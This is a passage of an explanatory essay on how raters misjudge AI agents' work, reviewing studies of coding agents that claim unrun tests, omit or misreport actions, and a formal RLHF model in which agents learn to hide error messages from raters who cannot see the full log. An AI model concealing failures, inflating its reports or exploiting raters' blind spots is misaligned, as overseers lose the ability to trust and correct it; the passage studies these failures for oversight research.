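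Visible effort is evidence of careful work when careful agents are more likely than careless ones to show it. Suppose careful agents leave a long log 80% of the time and careless agents 30% of the time. A rater who starts at even odds and sees a long log should then be 73% confident that the work was careful. If careless agents also begin to leave long logs 80% of the time, the same log should leave the rater at 50%. Training could cause this if raters reward length, because a language model can easily restate a plan or announce that a check is under way.

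A list of the pages an agent opened, with a relevant passage from each, is better evidence than a message that it is "reviewing sources", because the rater can look the passages up. The same is true of test output that someone else can reproduce. But an agent might do worse work in order to have more of this evidence to show.

Real effort can also be a bad sign. An agent that takes four hundred steps on a task may have been thorough, or it may have spent three hundred of them undoing its own mistakes. A rater would need to know what the extra steps were for before crediting them.

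### Telling these errors apart in ratings

Raters would show outcome bias if they scored the same process differently when only chance had changed the result. Some agent tasks make this easy to test. For example, if an agent sends a request to a server that fails at random, a researcher can record one run where the request succeeds and one where it fails, with identical steps up to that point. Each rater should see only one version, so that they can't just repeat their first score. They should also see everything the agent knew when it sent the request. The question must be about the agent's decisions, because the result ought to affect a score for how useful the final product was.

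If raters ignore circumstances such as task difficulty, they will score an agent higher when it gets easier tasks, even though its performance relative to other agents stays the same. Suppose agent A passes 90% of tasks on which similar agents average 90%, and agent B passes 60% of tasks on which similar agents average 40%. Raters who expect A to do better than B when both get the same new tasks are probably giving A credit for an easy assignment. Running both agents on the new tasks would show whether the raters were right.

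Raters may be rewarding visible effort if scores rise with the length of the log when correctness is held fixed. Suppose that, among runs whose output passes the same independent checks, those with short logs average 3.4 out of five and those with long logs average 3.9. Padding could explain the difference, but long logs may also come from harder tasks or contain checks that deserve credit. A cleaner test shows half the raters the original log of a single run, and the other half the same log with added progress messages that contain no new information. If the second group gives higher scores, the padding caused the increase. Repeating the test with a run whose output is wrong would show whether padding also helps bad work pass.

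## What agents' reports leave out and what reviewers miss

The experiments so far had people judge dice, rocks, films or other people. In 2026, researchers published several studies of agents themselves, mainly coding agents. Some compare what agents write about their work with logs of what they did, and others observe people checking that work. Most of these people are developers or other users, not paid raters, but they also have to judge work they mostly didn't see.

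### How much of the work a report mentions

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. In each session, the software around the agent automatically logs its actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command, so the agent doesn't choose what the log includes. Most sessions also end with a self-report.

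A language model split each self-report into separate claims. The researchers then matched claims to actions in the log, using file names and commands where they could and a language model where they couldn't. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log)

Across 5,115 sessions it averaged 0.906, so a typical report mentioned about one action in eleven.

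The high omission rate mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, each of which could match only one action. Four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, however well the agent chooses them. Even "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as mentioning a single edit. Reviewers also don't need to know about every file the agent opened. The omission rate shows how much a reviewer must infer, but not whether the agent left out anything important.

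Agents' reports left out about as much whether or not the work was good. When the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for session length and similar factors. A sparse report is therefore only a weak sign to reviewers that the work is bad.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, meaning how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. They had a language model read the report and list the types of action it implied, then compared that list with the log. They scored the match using F1, which combines the share of listed actions that match the log with the share of logged actions that appear in the list. The average F1 was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. That description is slightly generous, because if every listed action were correct,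 an F1 of 0.2 would mean that the list covered only a ninth of the log.

No human readers took part, and people would probably do the task differently. The model had instructions not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. People readily add such steps, as the experiments with stories about familiar routines showed. A developer who reads "fixed the login bug" will assume the agent first opened the relevant file, and will usually be right. People might therefore recover more of the log than the model did, but also add steps that never happened.

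### Claims with no action behind them

Some agents report work they didn't do. One agent in these sessions reported "All tests pass" but never ran the tests. Its log contained twelve actions, all of them file reads or text searches through the test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but it had only checked their status. A third reported creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code, when it had only looked up the results of an automated build and read some files.

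A reviewer with the log could catch all three, if they thought to look. A reviewer with only the report would probably fill in the missing test run, as the film viewers filled in the kick.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how common such claims are, because the language model they used to measure this was unreliable. It judged whether the log supported the claims that simple matching couldn't place. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but the human coder accepted only 36. The model accepted 37 claims that the coder couldn't find support for in the log, and rejected seven that the coder accepted. Agreement between the model and the coder was 0.185 on a standard measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

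The model's verdicts, combined with the simple matches, implied that 35% of all claims lacked support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from this figure, though the model's leniency suggests the true share is higher. The hand-coded results can't replace this estimate, because that sample contained only claims that were hard to match.

The model gave the agents too much credit even though it had relevant parts of the log. This failure should worry anyone who plans to have a model, rather than a person, check agents' reports.

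### False reports that developers noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for places where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, an agent would say that an upload or deployment had succeeded, and the next message showed that it hadn't.

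This figure covers only episodes in which the developer noticed the problem and complained in the chat. It leaves out false reports that fooled the developer, so it isn't the rate at which agents write false reports. The same limit applies to another figure. Where the chat showed that the agent or the developer had fixed the problem, 91% of the fixes came from the agent after the developer pushed back. But only 9% of episodes showed a fix, and the data exclude cases where an agent corrected its own mistake before anyone objected.

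Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers complained less often per message they sent, but misreporting made up a growing share of their complaints. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting, since honesty is harder to measure. The share might also have grown because command-line sessions became more common. Misreporting made up 27% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20% in code editors. Within each group, the rise was too small to be statistically reliable.

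The two sets of findings are also not fully independent, because Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often state a plan before they act. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recovered a plan from 2,646 sessions and found that agents never carried out about 28% of the planned steps. They then tested whether the final report looked more like the plan or the log.

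To do this they reduced all three records to sequences of action types, such as "read", "write" and "execute". They counted how many steps of the report also appeared in the plan, in the same order though not necessarily next to each other, and did the same with the log. Their repair index is the difference:

repair = (report steps that fit the plan − report steps that fit the log) / all steps in the report

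Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, does the same with a second file, then stops. It reports an edit and a test run. Both reported steps were in the plan, but the log shows only the edit, so the index is (2 − 1) / 2, or 0.5.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans. Reports usually fitted the log better when agents had followed their plans, and usually fitted the plan better when agents had departed furthest from it.

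The definitions produce part of this pattern. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, its log contains the whole plan, so any report steps that fit the plan must also fit the log, and the index can't be positive. As the agent departs further from the plan, the highest possible value of the index rises, even if the plan doesn't influence the report. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but this doesn't remove the problem. In the sessions with the largest departures, the definitions allow a positive index but don't force one, and the median was positive, so these sessions are better evidence. Some of the drift towards the plan is probably real, but it's hard to say how much.

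### How developers check the work

Such drift would undermine a shortcut that some developers use. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week or more. They rarely watched an agent work and did most of their checking afterwards. Several then relied heavily on the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it and that a good plan meant good work. Some also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

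If an agent abandons its plan and then writes a report that resembles the plan, neither matches what happened. A developer who compares the two will still be reassured because they agree.

Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Of the 17 people interviewed, 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews are from July and August 2025, so they describe people's habits with older agents.

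In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script for processing Excel files. The engineers concentrated hardest at the start, when they checked the instructions and mostly read the plan carefully. While the agent worked, two of them looked away from the screen, and a third said, "I'm not reading all of that." At the end, they mainly checked whether the output looked right.

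The researchers then tested the four engineers' memory without letting them look back at the code. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could reliably explain what the first function did. Nobody needs to know the number of functions, and four people from one company can't establish a general trend. Still, the engineers gave most of their attention to the plan, before there was any work to judge. Raters who did the same would later have little to base their judgments on except the plan and the result.

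### Wrong answers from a reasonable process

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested what people miss when they have a detailed record of an agent's work. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

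In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. In one, the agent had to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price.

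Another task was to order a pizza. In one attempt, the log showed three items being added to the online shopping cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed that all three had been added.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a text summary with statements linked to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They could open the full record at any time.

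| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves. This is outcome bias in reverse, because they judged a result by the process that seemed to have produced it. A sensible process is evidence for a right answer, but an agent can open the right page on the right website and still misread the price, and a flowchart of its steps would not show the error.

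The ranking of the three summaries is much less certain. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best summary from the worst. The researchers also used different tasks for each summary, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

The third study, with 12 new participants, compared the ordinary Magentic-UI record with an improved interface that added a list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong.

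| | Ordinary record | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect sizes give each difference in standard deviations. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. People seemed to find errors faster with the new interface, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Only the interval for the difference in confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

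The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary record. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so they caught the same number of errors with both.

A sample this small can establish that a mistake happens and suggest why. Here, people familiar with agents accepted wrong answers even though the researchers had asked them to check and given them the full record. But 12 people are too few to show how often reviewers in general miss errors, or which display is best. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain.

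The rise in confidence deserves a larger study because, if it holds up, it would make the new interface harmful in practice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused it. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so requirements the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got ticks.

### Confidence after a passing check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a larger experiment. They gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a subtle defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could see the code and run it with their own examples.

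Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. A passing check ruled out obvious faults but gave no information about subtle ones, because the code would have passed with or without them. Participants had read this in the instructions, but many seem to have treated a pass as covering everything.

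People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one subtle defect but missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, out of five, for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, because people who generally gave high ratings were not necessarily more careful than those who gave low ones. Finding a defect may also make people feel that they were thorough, so success might partly explain the higher ratings.

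Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of subtle defects, up from 28%, though their confidence hardly changed. Feedback also helped receivers in the disclosure game. But all the participants in this experiment got feedback, so their improvement could have come from practice.

Seeing an obvious failure helped less. People fixed 39% of subtle defects before they saw code that failed its checks, and 40% afterwards. They did better when the subtle defect came immediately after the obvious one than when a correct task came in between. This suggests that extra vigilance fades quickly, but the comparison rests on only 35 cases.

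### Seeing a step and knowing that it matters

People don't always act on a problematic step they can see. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer such actions under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to step in when one occurred did not improve as much. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement.

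People do much better when someone tells them what to look for. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a visual display of coding agents' actions and tested it with 20 people, who answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. People got 95% of the questions right with the display, in an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with an ordinary text log.

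This is a far clearer benefit than Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Each of Yan and colleagues' questions directed people to something in the record, while the Magentic-UI participants had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. A good display can make recorded steps much easier to understand without helping people notice that one is missing.

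Yan and colleagues also interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned whether agents reliably summarize their own work. Their doubts are sensible, but a reviewer who distrusts summaries in general still doesn't know which sentence in a particular summary is false.

### What reviewers believe about a particular step

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have asked reviewers how likely it is that an agent took a specific unseen step and then checked their answers against the full log. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, but they asked only how confident people were in the finished code.

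Reviewers can give the same confidence rating while holding different beliefs about what an agent did. For example, two reviewers might both give 4 out of 5 to the agent that reported "All tests pass" after running only text searches. One might believe that the tests ran. The other might doubt that they ran but think the code change too simple to break anything. Only the first reviewer is mistaken about what the agent did and would have a reason to revise the rating after seeing the log.

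## How a rater's mistaken belief becomes the agent's reward

When raters' scores also train the agent, a false belief about one trajectory can shape how the agent behaves in later ones. In a mathematical model of this process by Lang and colleagues, raters who are too ready to assume success when the log shows nothing can teach the agent to hide failures. The agent can also learn to do worse work if raters doubt such a log too much, because the better choice then looks suspicious to them.

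### From belief to reward

The return of a trajectory is a single number for how good it was by the rater's own standards. Lang and colleagues call the true return G. A rater who can't see the whole trajectory can't judge it by G directly. They see a display and form a belief, B, which gives a probability to each history that might lie behind it. The return they perceive is the average of G over those histories, weighted by B:

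perceived return = Σ B(history | display) × G(history)

The probabilities must sum to 1, but they don't have to be reasonable. The model can describe raters who treat an excerpt as a fair sample, assume that nothing happened when nothing is reported, or fill in a missing step. Each kind of rater has a different B.

The main example is the assistant that can hide error messages. It first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. If it tries, it can leave logging open, which shows either result, or add a command that discards errors but still shows a success message. Users may dislike a hidden failure more than a visible one, so the example includes an adjustable penalty for hiding, set to 1 here.

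If a log shows that the drivers were installed and then shows nothing more, either the assistant stopped there or CUDA failed and the assistant hid the error. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid an error, the perceived return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

| After installing the drivers | What the log shows next | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | Nothing | 1 | 0.4 |
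| CUDA installs | Success message | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, with open logging | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, with errors hidden | Nothing | −5 | 0.4 |

Raters in the model usually pick the trajectory that seems better, and do so more reliably when the difference seems larger:

P(rater picks X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(perceived return of Y − perceived return of X))

The full formula also includes a factor for the rater's consistency, which equals 1 here. A rater who saw everything would value the hidden failure at −5 and the visible one at −4, and would pick the hidden failure 27% of the time. The rater who sees only the logs values the hidden failure at 0.4 instead of −5, and so picks it 99% of the time.

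Standard RLHF inverts this formula to infer rewards from choices, but assumes that raters saw the full trajectories. It therefore treats the 99% preference for the hidden failure as evidence that its true return is 4.4 points higher than the visible one's. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns the perceived return of every trajectory, up to a constant added to all of them. The training data don't reveal the mistake, because the rater chose consistently and the reward model predicts those choices well. The agent then learns whatever behaviour has the highest average perceived return.

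Lang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the agent on raters' choices without a separate reward model. They also show that a developer who knew B exactly could sometimes recover the true returns from those choices.

### Why hiding errors pays

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, open logging leads to 11 or −4 with equal probability, an average of 3.5. Concealment leads to 11 or −5, an average of 3.0. But when the installation fails under concealment, the rater sees a silent log and counts it as 0.4 instead of −5, so concealment seems to be worth (11 + 0.4) / 2, or 5.7.

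| What the agent does | True average return | Perceived average return |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA with open logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, even though a rater who could see what happened would prefer open logging. The true loss is only half a point, but the rater overestimates the agent's value by 2.7 points.

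A more suspicious rater can prevent this, but only if the suspicion is very strong. Concealment changes what the rater sees only when the assistant fails, so it increases the assistant's reward as long as the rater prefers a silent log to an error message. The silent log is worth 1 − 6 × suspicion to the rater, and the error message is worth −4, so the rater prefers the silent log until suspicion reaches 5/6, or about 83%. Even a rater who thinks it as likely as not that the assistant is hiding a failure rates a silent log above an error message. Receivers in the disclosure games made the same kind of mistake when they treated silence as bad news but underestimated how bad it was.

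The threshold depends on how much the rater minds concealment, not on how often the installation works. If a hidden failure is r points worse than a visible one, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r), so a rater with 10% suspicion would deter concealment only if r were more than 45.

Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training a small simulated agent under a range of penalties and levels of suspicion. The agent switched from concealment to open logging exactly where the formula predicted. But the simulated rater's choices also followed the formula exactly, so the experiment confirms the algebra without testing how people behave. Experiments with human raters and trained language models are needed to show whether real ratings have such effects.

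### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error for each trajectory:

overestimation error = perceived return − true return, or 0 if that is negative

underestimation error = true return − perceived return, or 0 if that is negative

They then average each error over the trajectories produced by a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the example, the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 5.4 points. Under concealment, half of all runs end in a hidden failure, so the average overestimation error is 2.7. With open logging, both errors are zero.

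Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher perceived return. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return. The natural reference is the truly optimal policy, the one with the highest average G.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, who co-developed the model, illustrates both failures with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because the parents think the house is cleaner than it is. Repeatedly carrying a broom through the living room so that the parents notice is overjustification. The parents correctly conclude that the child is cleaning, but the cleaning takes longer and the child gets in the way of the television.

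Neither definition requires an intention to mislead, and Emmons described deceptive inflation as something an agent can learn by trial and error.

The central theorem assumes that the same trajectory always produces the same display. Under that assumption, a policy that is optimal for raters but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select.

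The proof is short. For any trajectory, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so overestimation minus underestimation always equals perceived return minus true return. The same holds for averages. The policy that raters favour has a higher perceived return and a lower true return, so the difference between the two has grown:

rise in overestimation + fall in underestimation = gain in perceived return + loss in true return

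The right-hand side is positive, so at least one term on the left must be positive. A rise in both overestimation and perceived return is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in both underestimation and true return is called overjustification. The example shows deceptive inflation, because overestimation rises by 2.7 and perceived return rises by 2.2. Underestimation stays at zero, and true return falls by 0.5.

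The condition that RLHF would not select the truly optimal policy excludes ties. At a suspicion of exactly 5/6, concealment and open logging look equally good to the rater, and no other policy looks better. Concealment is truly worse, but it meets neither definition because it has gained no perceived return and there was no underestimation to reduce.

This proof is little more than arithmetic, and the theorem does not show how often raters are wrong, how large the damage is or which of the two failures to expect. The same arithmetic does limit the damage, as *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. The loss in true return can't exceed the difference between the rating errors of the two policies. Errors therefore do harm only when they favour one behaviour over another. A rater who scores everything two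 points too high does no harm, because the error is the same for every policy.

It is also not enough for ratings to be accurate on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that even if a reward model is right on average over the comparisons it learned from, optimisation will still push the agent towards the responses the model overrates most.

The arithmetic also applies when no agent is being trained. If a team rates two agents and picks the one with the higher average, but that agent is worse, the raters must have overestimated it relative to the other.

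### The cost of suspicion

Too little suspicion rewards concealment, but assuming the worst about every silent log can penalize correct behavior. Lang and colleagues show this with a case in which CUDA is much less likely to install. With a success probability of 0.1, trying isn't worthwhile, so the assistant should install the drivers and stop. That leaves a silent log, and a rater who assigns a 90% probability to concealment after silence perceives the log's value as 1 − 6 × 0.9, or −4.4.

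| What the agent does | True average return | Perceived average return |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA with open logging | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −4.4 |

Open logging looks best to this rater, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times out of ten. The rater can at least tell from the error messages that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 points of true reward to eliminate an underestimation error of 5.4 points.

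If the rater's suspicion falls below 5/6, the result is even worse, because the agent learns to try installing CUDA and hide the errors. To the rater, trying and hiding the errors always looks better than stopping, because a hidden failure looks exactly like stopping and an occasional success looks much better. Lang and colleagues show that this holds whenever the chance of CUDA installing is above zero but below one in three, the point at which trying becomes worthwhile. In that range, no fixed level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy.

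This mistake would also be hard to find by checking ratings. The trained agent logs every success and failure, so the rater scores all its trajectories correctly, and a team that compared those scores with the full record would find no errors. The rater would score stopping incorrectly, but the agent no longer stops, so an audit would have to include trajectories from other policies to find the mistake.

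In a second example, raters' suspicion leads the assistant to produce a cluttered log. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and can either stop or try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success earns a reward of 5 and failure a reward of −1. Default logging prints only errors, so silence can mean either that NumPy installed or that the assistant never tried. Verbose logging also confirms successes, but raters dislike the long output this adds, which lowers the reward by 1. With even odds of success, the true average reward is 2 for default logging, 1.5 for verbose logging and 0 for stopping.

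Raters never teach the agent to use default logging here. If they see no output and think there is a more than 30% chance that the installation succeeded, the agent learns to stop after Python, because it gets credit for an installation it never attempted. If they think the chance is less than 30%, it learns verbose logging, because the log then shows them when an installation succeeds. The agent's behaviour in the simulation also largely matched this prediction, except in four settings where it used verbose logging when the formula predicted it would stop.

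The first outcome shows that the definition of overjustification covers more than its name suggests. An agent that stops after Python benefits from deceptive inflation, but it also avoids the successful, silent installations that raters underestimate. Its underestimation error and true return therefore both fall, which meets the definition of overjustification even though the agent has shown raters nothing.

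Filan described overjustification as a tax on caution, and Emmons agreed. If people had no reason to worry about concealment, agents wouldn't need to spend effort proving their honesty. Some of that effort is probably worthwhile because it tells developers what the agent is doing, a benefit that the return from a single task doesn't include. Emmons saw overjustification more as a trade-off between two things people want than as a new danger.

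### Knowing the agent

These problems would disappear if raters knew how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues prove that if a rater knows the policy and the display rule, understands the environment and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the average perceived return equals the average true return. This holds even if the display is blank, because the rater could work out the policy's average return.

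The result concerns averages, so the rater can still be wrong about individual trajectories. In the case where CUDA installs half the time, suppose the agent stops in 50 of 100 runs and tries CUDA with errors hidden in the other 50. It will produce 25 success messages and 75 silent logs, 25 of which hide a failure. A rater who knows all this gives each silent log a return of −1. The perceived average is (25 × 11 − 75 × 1) / 100 = 2.0, which equals the true average. But the rater has scored every stop two points too low and every hidden failure four points too high.

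If the developers now train on those scores, the agent will learn to conceal every time, because with silent logs at −1, always concealing earns an average of 5, compared with 3.5 for open logging and −1 for stopping. Every silent log will then hide a failure, and the rater's estimate that one third of them do, which was correct for the earlier agent, will be far too low. Correct beliefs about the current agent can therefore be wrong about the agent that training on them produces, unless the rater updates them as the agent changes.

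Filan described this as an equilibrium problem, because raters' beliefs shape the agent they are about. In the example, any suspicion below 5/6 produces an agent that always conceals, so the correct level of suspicion would be 100%. Suspicion above 5/6 produces an agent that logs everything, so the rater never sees a silent log again. The rater must then stay suspicious of something that no longer happens, because if their suspicion falls below 5/6, concealing will again bring the agent more reward. Emmons said the authors had considered choosing the belief strategically, to get a better agent instead of a more accurate rating, but their paper does not analyse how training reaches an equilibrium.

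According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), if the assistant's policy is fixed, a person who knows that policy and how the environment works can form well-calibrated beliefs, even if the assistant interferes with what they see. Interference then makes the person less certain, but not systematically wrong. If the policy changes from round to round, the person also needs to know the rule by which it changes. The person doesn't need exact knowledge if they have accurate probabilities over the possible policies.

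Raters usually score an agent that is still changing, without knowing how the latest update affected it. Even with full knowledge, many would make mistakes, as Enke's participants did.

### What the model assumes

In the model, the rater has one fixed belief for each display throughout training. Real raters can learn from feedback, as receivers in the disclosure games did. The model therefore fits raters who never find out what they missed better than those who regularly do.

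Lang and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unrealistic to assume raters assign probabilities to complete histories. Lang and Forré propose that people think in terms of features, such as whether the software works or whether something else broke. A trajectory's true return is then the sum of its features, weighted by how much the rater cares about each one, and its perceived return is the same sum using the features the rater believes are present. This version also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it. The two error measures still work because they depend only on each trajectory's perceived and true returns.

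The formula for choices is more doubtful. It estimates how much better one option is from how often raters choose it, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows how this can fail. Nearly everyone would prefer a text with an obvious spelling mistake fixed, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the formula treats both improvements as equally important. In the paper's experiments, the formula did not hold and predicted raters' direct scores poorly.

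The two CUDA results depend only on how the rater ranks the logs. At 10% suspicion, the rater ranks a silent log above an error message, so replacing error messages with silence increases the agent's reward under any reward that preserves the ranking. At 90% suspicion, the rater ranks a silent log below both a success and an error message, so trying CUDA openly gets a higher reward than stopping. Only the case of verbose logging with a distrustful rater depends on how much better one log looks than another.

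A different objection is that people may not choose between clips by return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared this usual account with one based on regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best ones available. Regret better predicted people's choices between clips of a grid-based game. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that return rarely describes such choices accurately, because people also consider luck and the situations in which a clip starts and ends.

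Judging only the agent's decisions could change the installation example considerably. If CUDA installs half the time, trying it with open logging is the best decision even when it fails, so the rater would not mark the agent down for a visible failure. From a silent log, the rater could only conclude that the agent had stopped too early or hidden an error. Concealment would then never improve the agent's rating, regardless of how suspicious the rater was. But the rater would have to know the odds and ignore the result, and experiments on outcome bias suggest that many people don't ignore it.

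Developers may have some influence over which rule raters follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people's choices closely matched a given rule, either summed reward or regret, when the researchers showed them the numbers for that rule or trained them to use it. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings. In a follow-up, people who had to apply their training to a new task no longer followed one of the rules, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.

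No rule for choosing between displays can solve the problem in every case. Lang and colleagues prove this with an agent that has three possible actions. The first usually gives the best result, but occasionally gives a worse one that looks different. The second always gives a worse result that looks identical to the best one. The third always gives the result that looks different. If raters favour the look of the best result, the agent learns the second action instead of the first, because the second produces that look every time. If they favour the other look, it learns the third.

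The last assumption, that the display depends only on the state of the world, matters less than it appears to. The installation example treats a hidden failure and a visible failure as different states, so it already covers one way of controlling the log. Li and colleagues let the display depend on the whole trajectory, including the agent's actions, and their limit on the damage still holds.

If a tool shows raters random excerpts, the same trajectory will look good on some occasions and bad on others. Raters' choices then no longer translate exactly into the trajectory's average perceived return, so the proof that RLHF maximises average perceived return fails. Perceived and true returns can still be compared for any two policies whose averages are known, but training may not select the policy with the higher perceived average.

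## Which of these errors an agent could exploit

A rater's error can become the agent's habit when some worse behaviour scores better because of it. Four tests help to pick out the errors that can have this effect:

1. The error raises the score of worse work relative to better work.
2. The agent's behaviour can trigger the error.
3. Enough raters make the error for the behaviour to raise the average score.
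4. Training would find the behaviour.

General leniency fails the first test, because it raises every score equally.

Raters have to share an error for an agent to exploit it, because a model in training usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model can benefit only from tricks that work on average across all raters. A trick can work on average even if many raters see through it. Suppose half of a panel overlooks a missing test result and gives the report one point more than it would give an honest report of the failure, while the other half is suspicious and gives it half a point less. The omission still raises the average rating by a quarter of a point. If the suspicious half took off one and a half points instead, the omission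 would lower the average by a quarter of a point.

An agent rated by its own users may need far less agreement among raters, since a conversation can reveal what sort of person the user is. Suppose a trick raises ratings by two points among 2% of users and lowers them by a tenth of a point among everyone else. Using it on everyone lowers the average rating by about 0.06 points, but using it only on the susceptible 2% raises the average by 0.04.

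Training can reward only what the agent tries. If an agent leaves a failed test out of one report in a hundred, a thousand runs will give raters about ten chances to reward the omission. A trick that needs several unlikely steps in the right order may never come up. Safety training makes bad behaviour rarer at the start, but it may not stop the agent from learning it. Williams and colleagues began with a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of their settings, and relied on random sampling to find behaviour that scored better. Harmful behaviour still emerged within a few rounds of training.

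| Error | Favours worse work? | Can the agent trigger it? | Do raters share it? | Would training find it? | Verdict and its basis |
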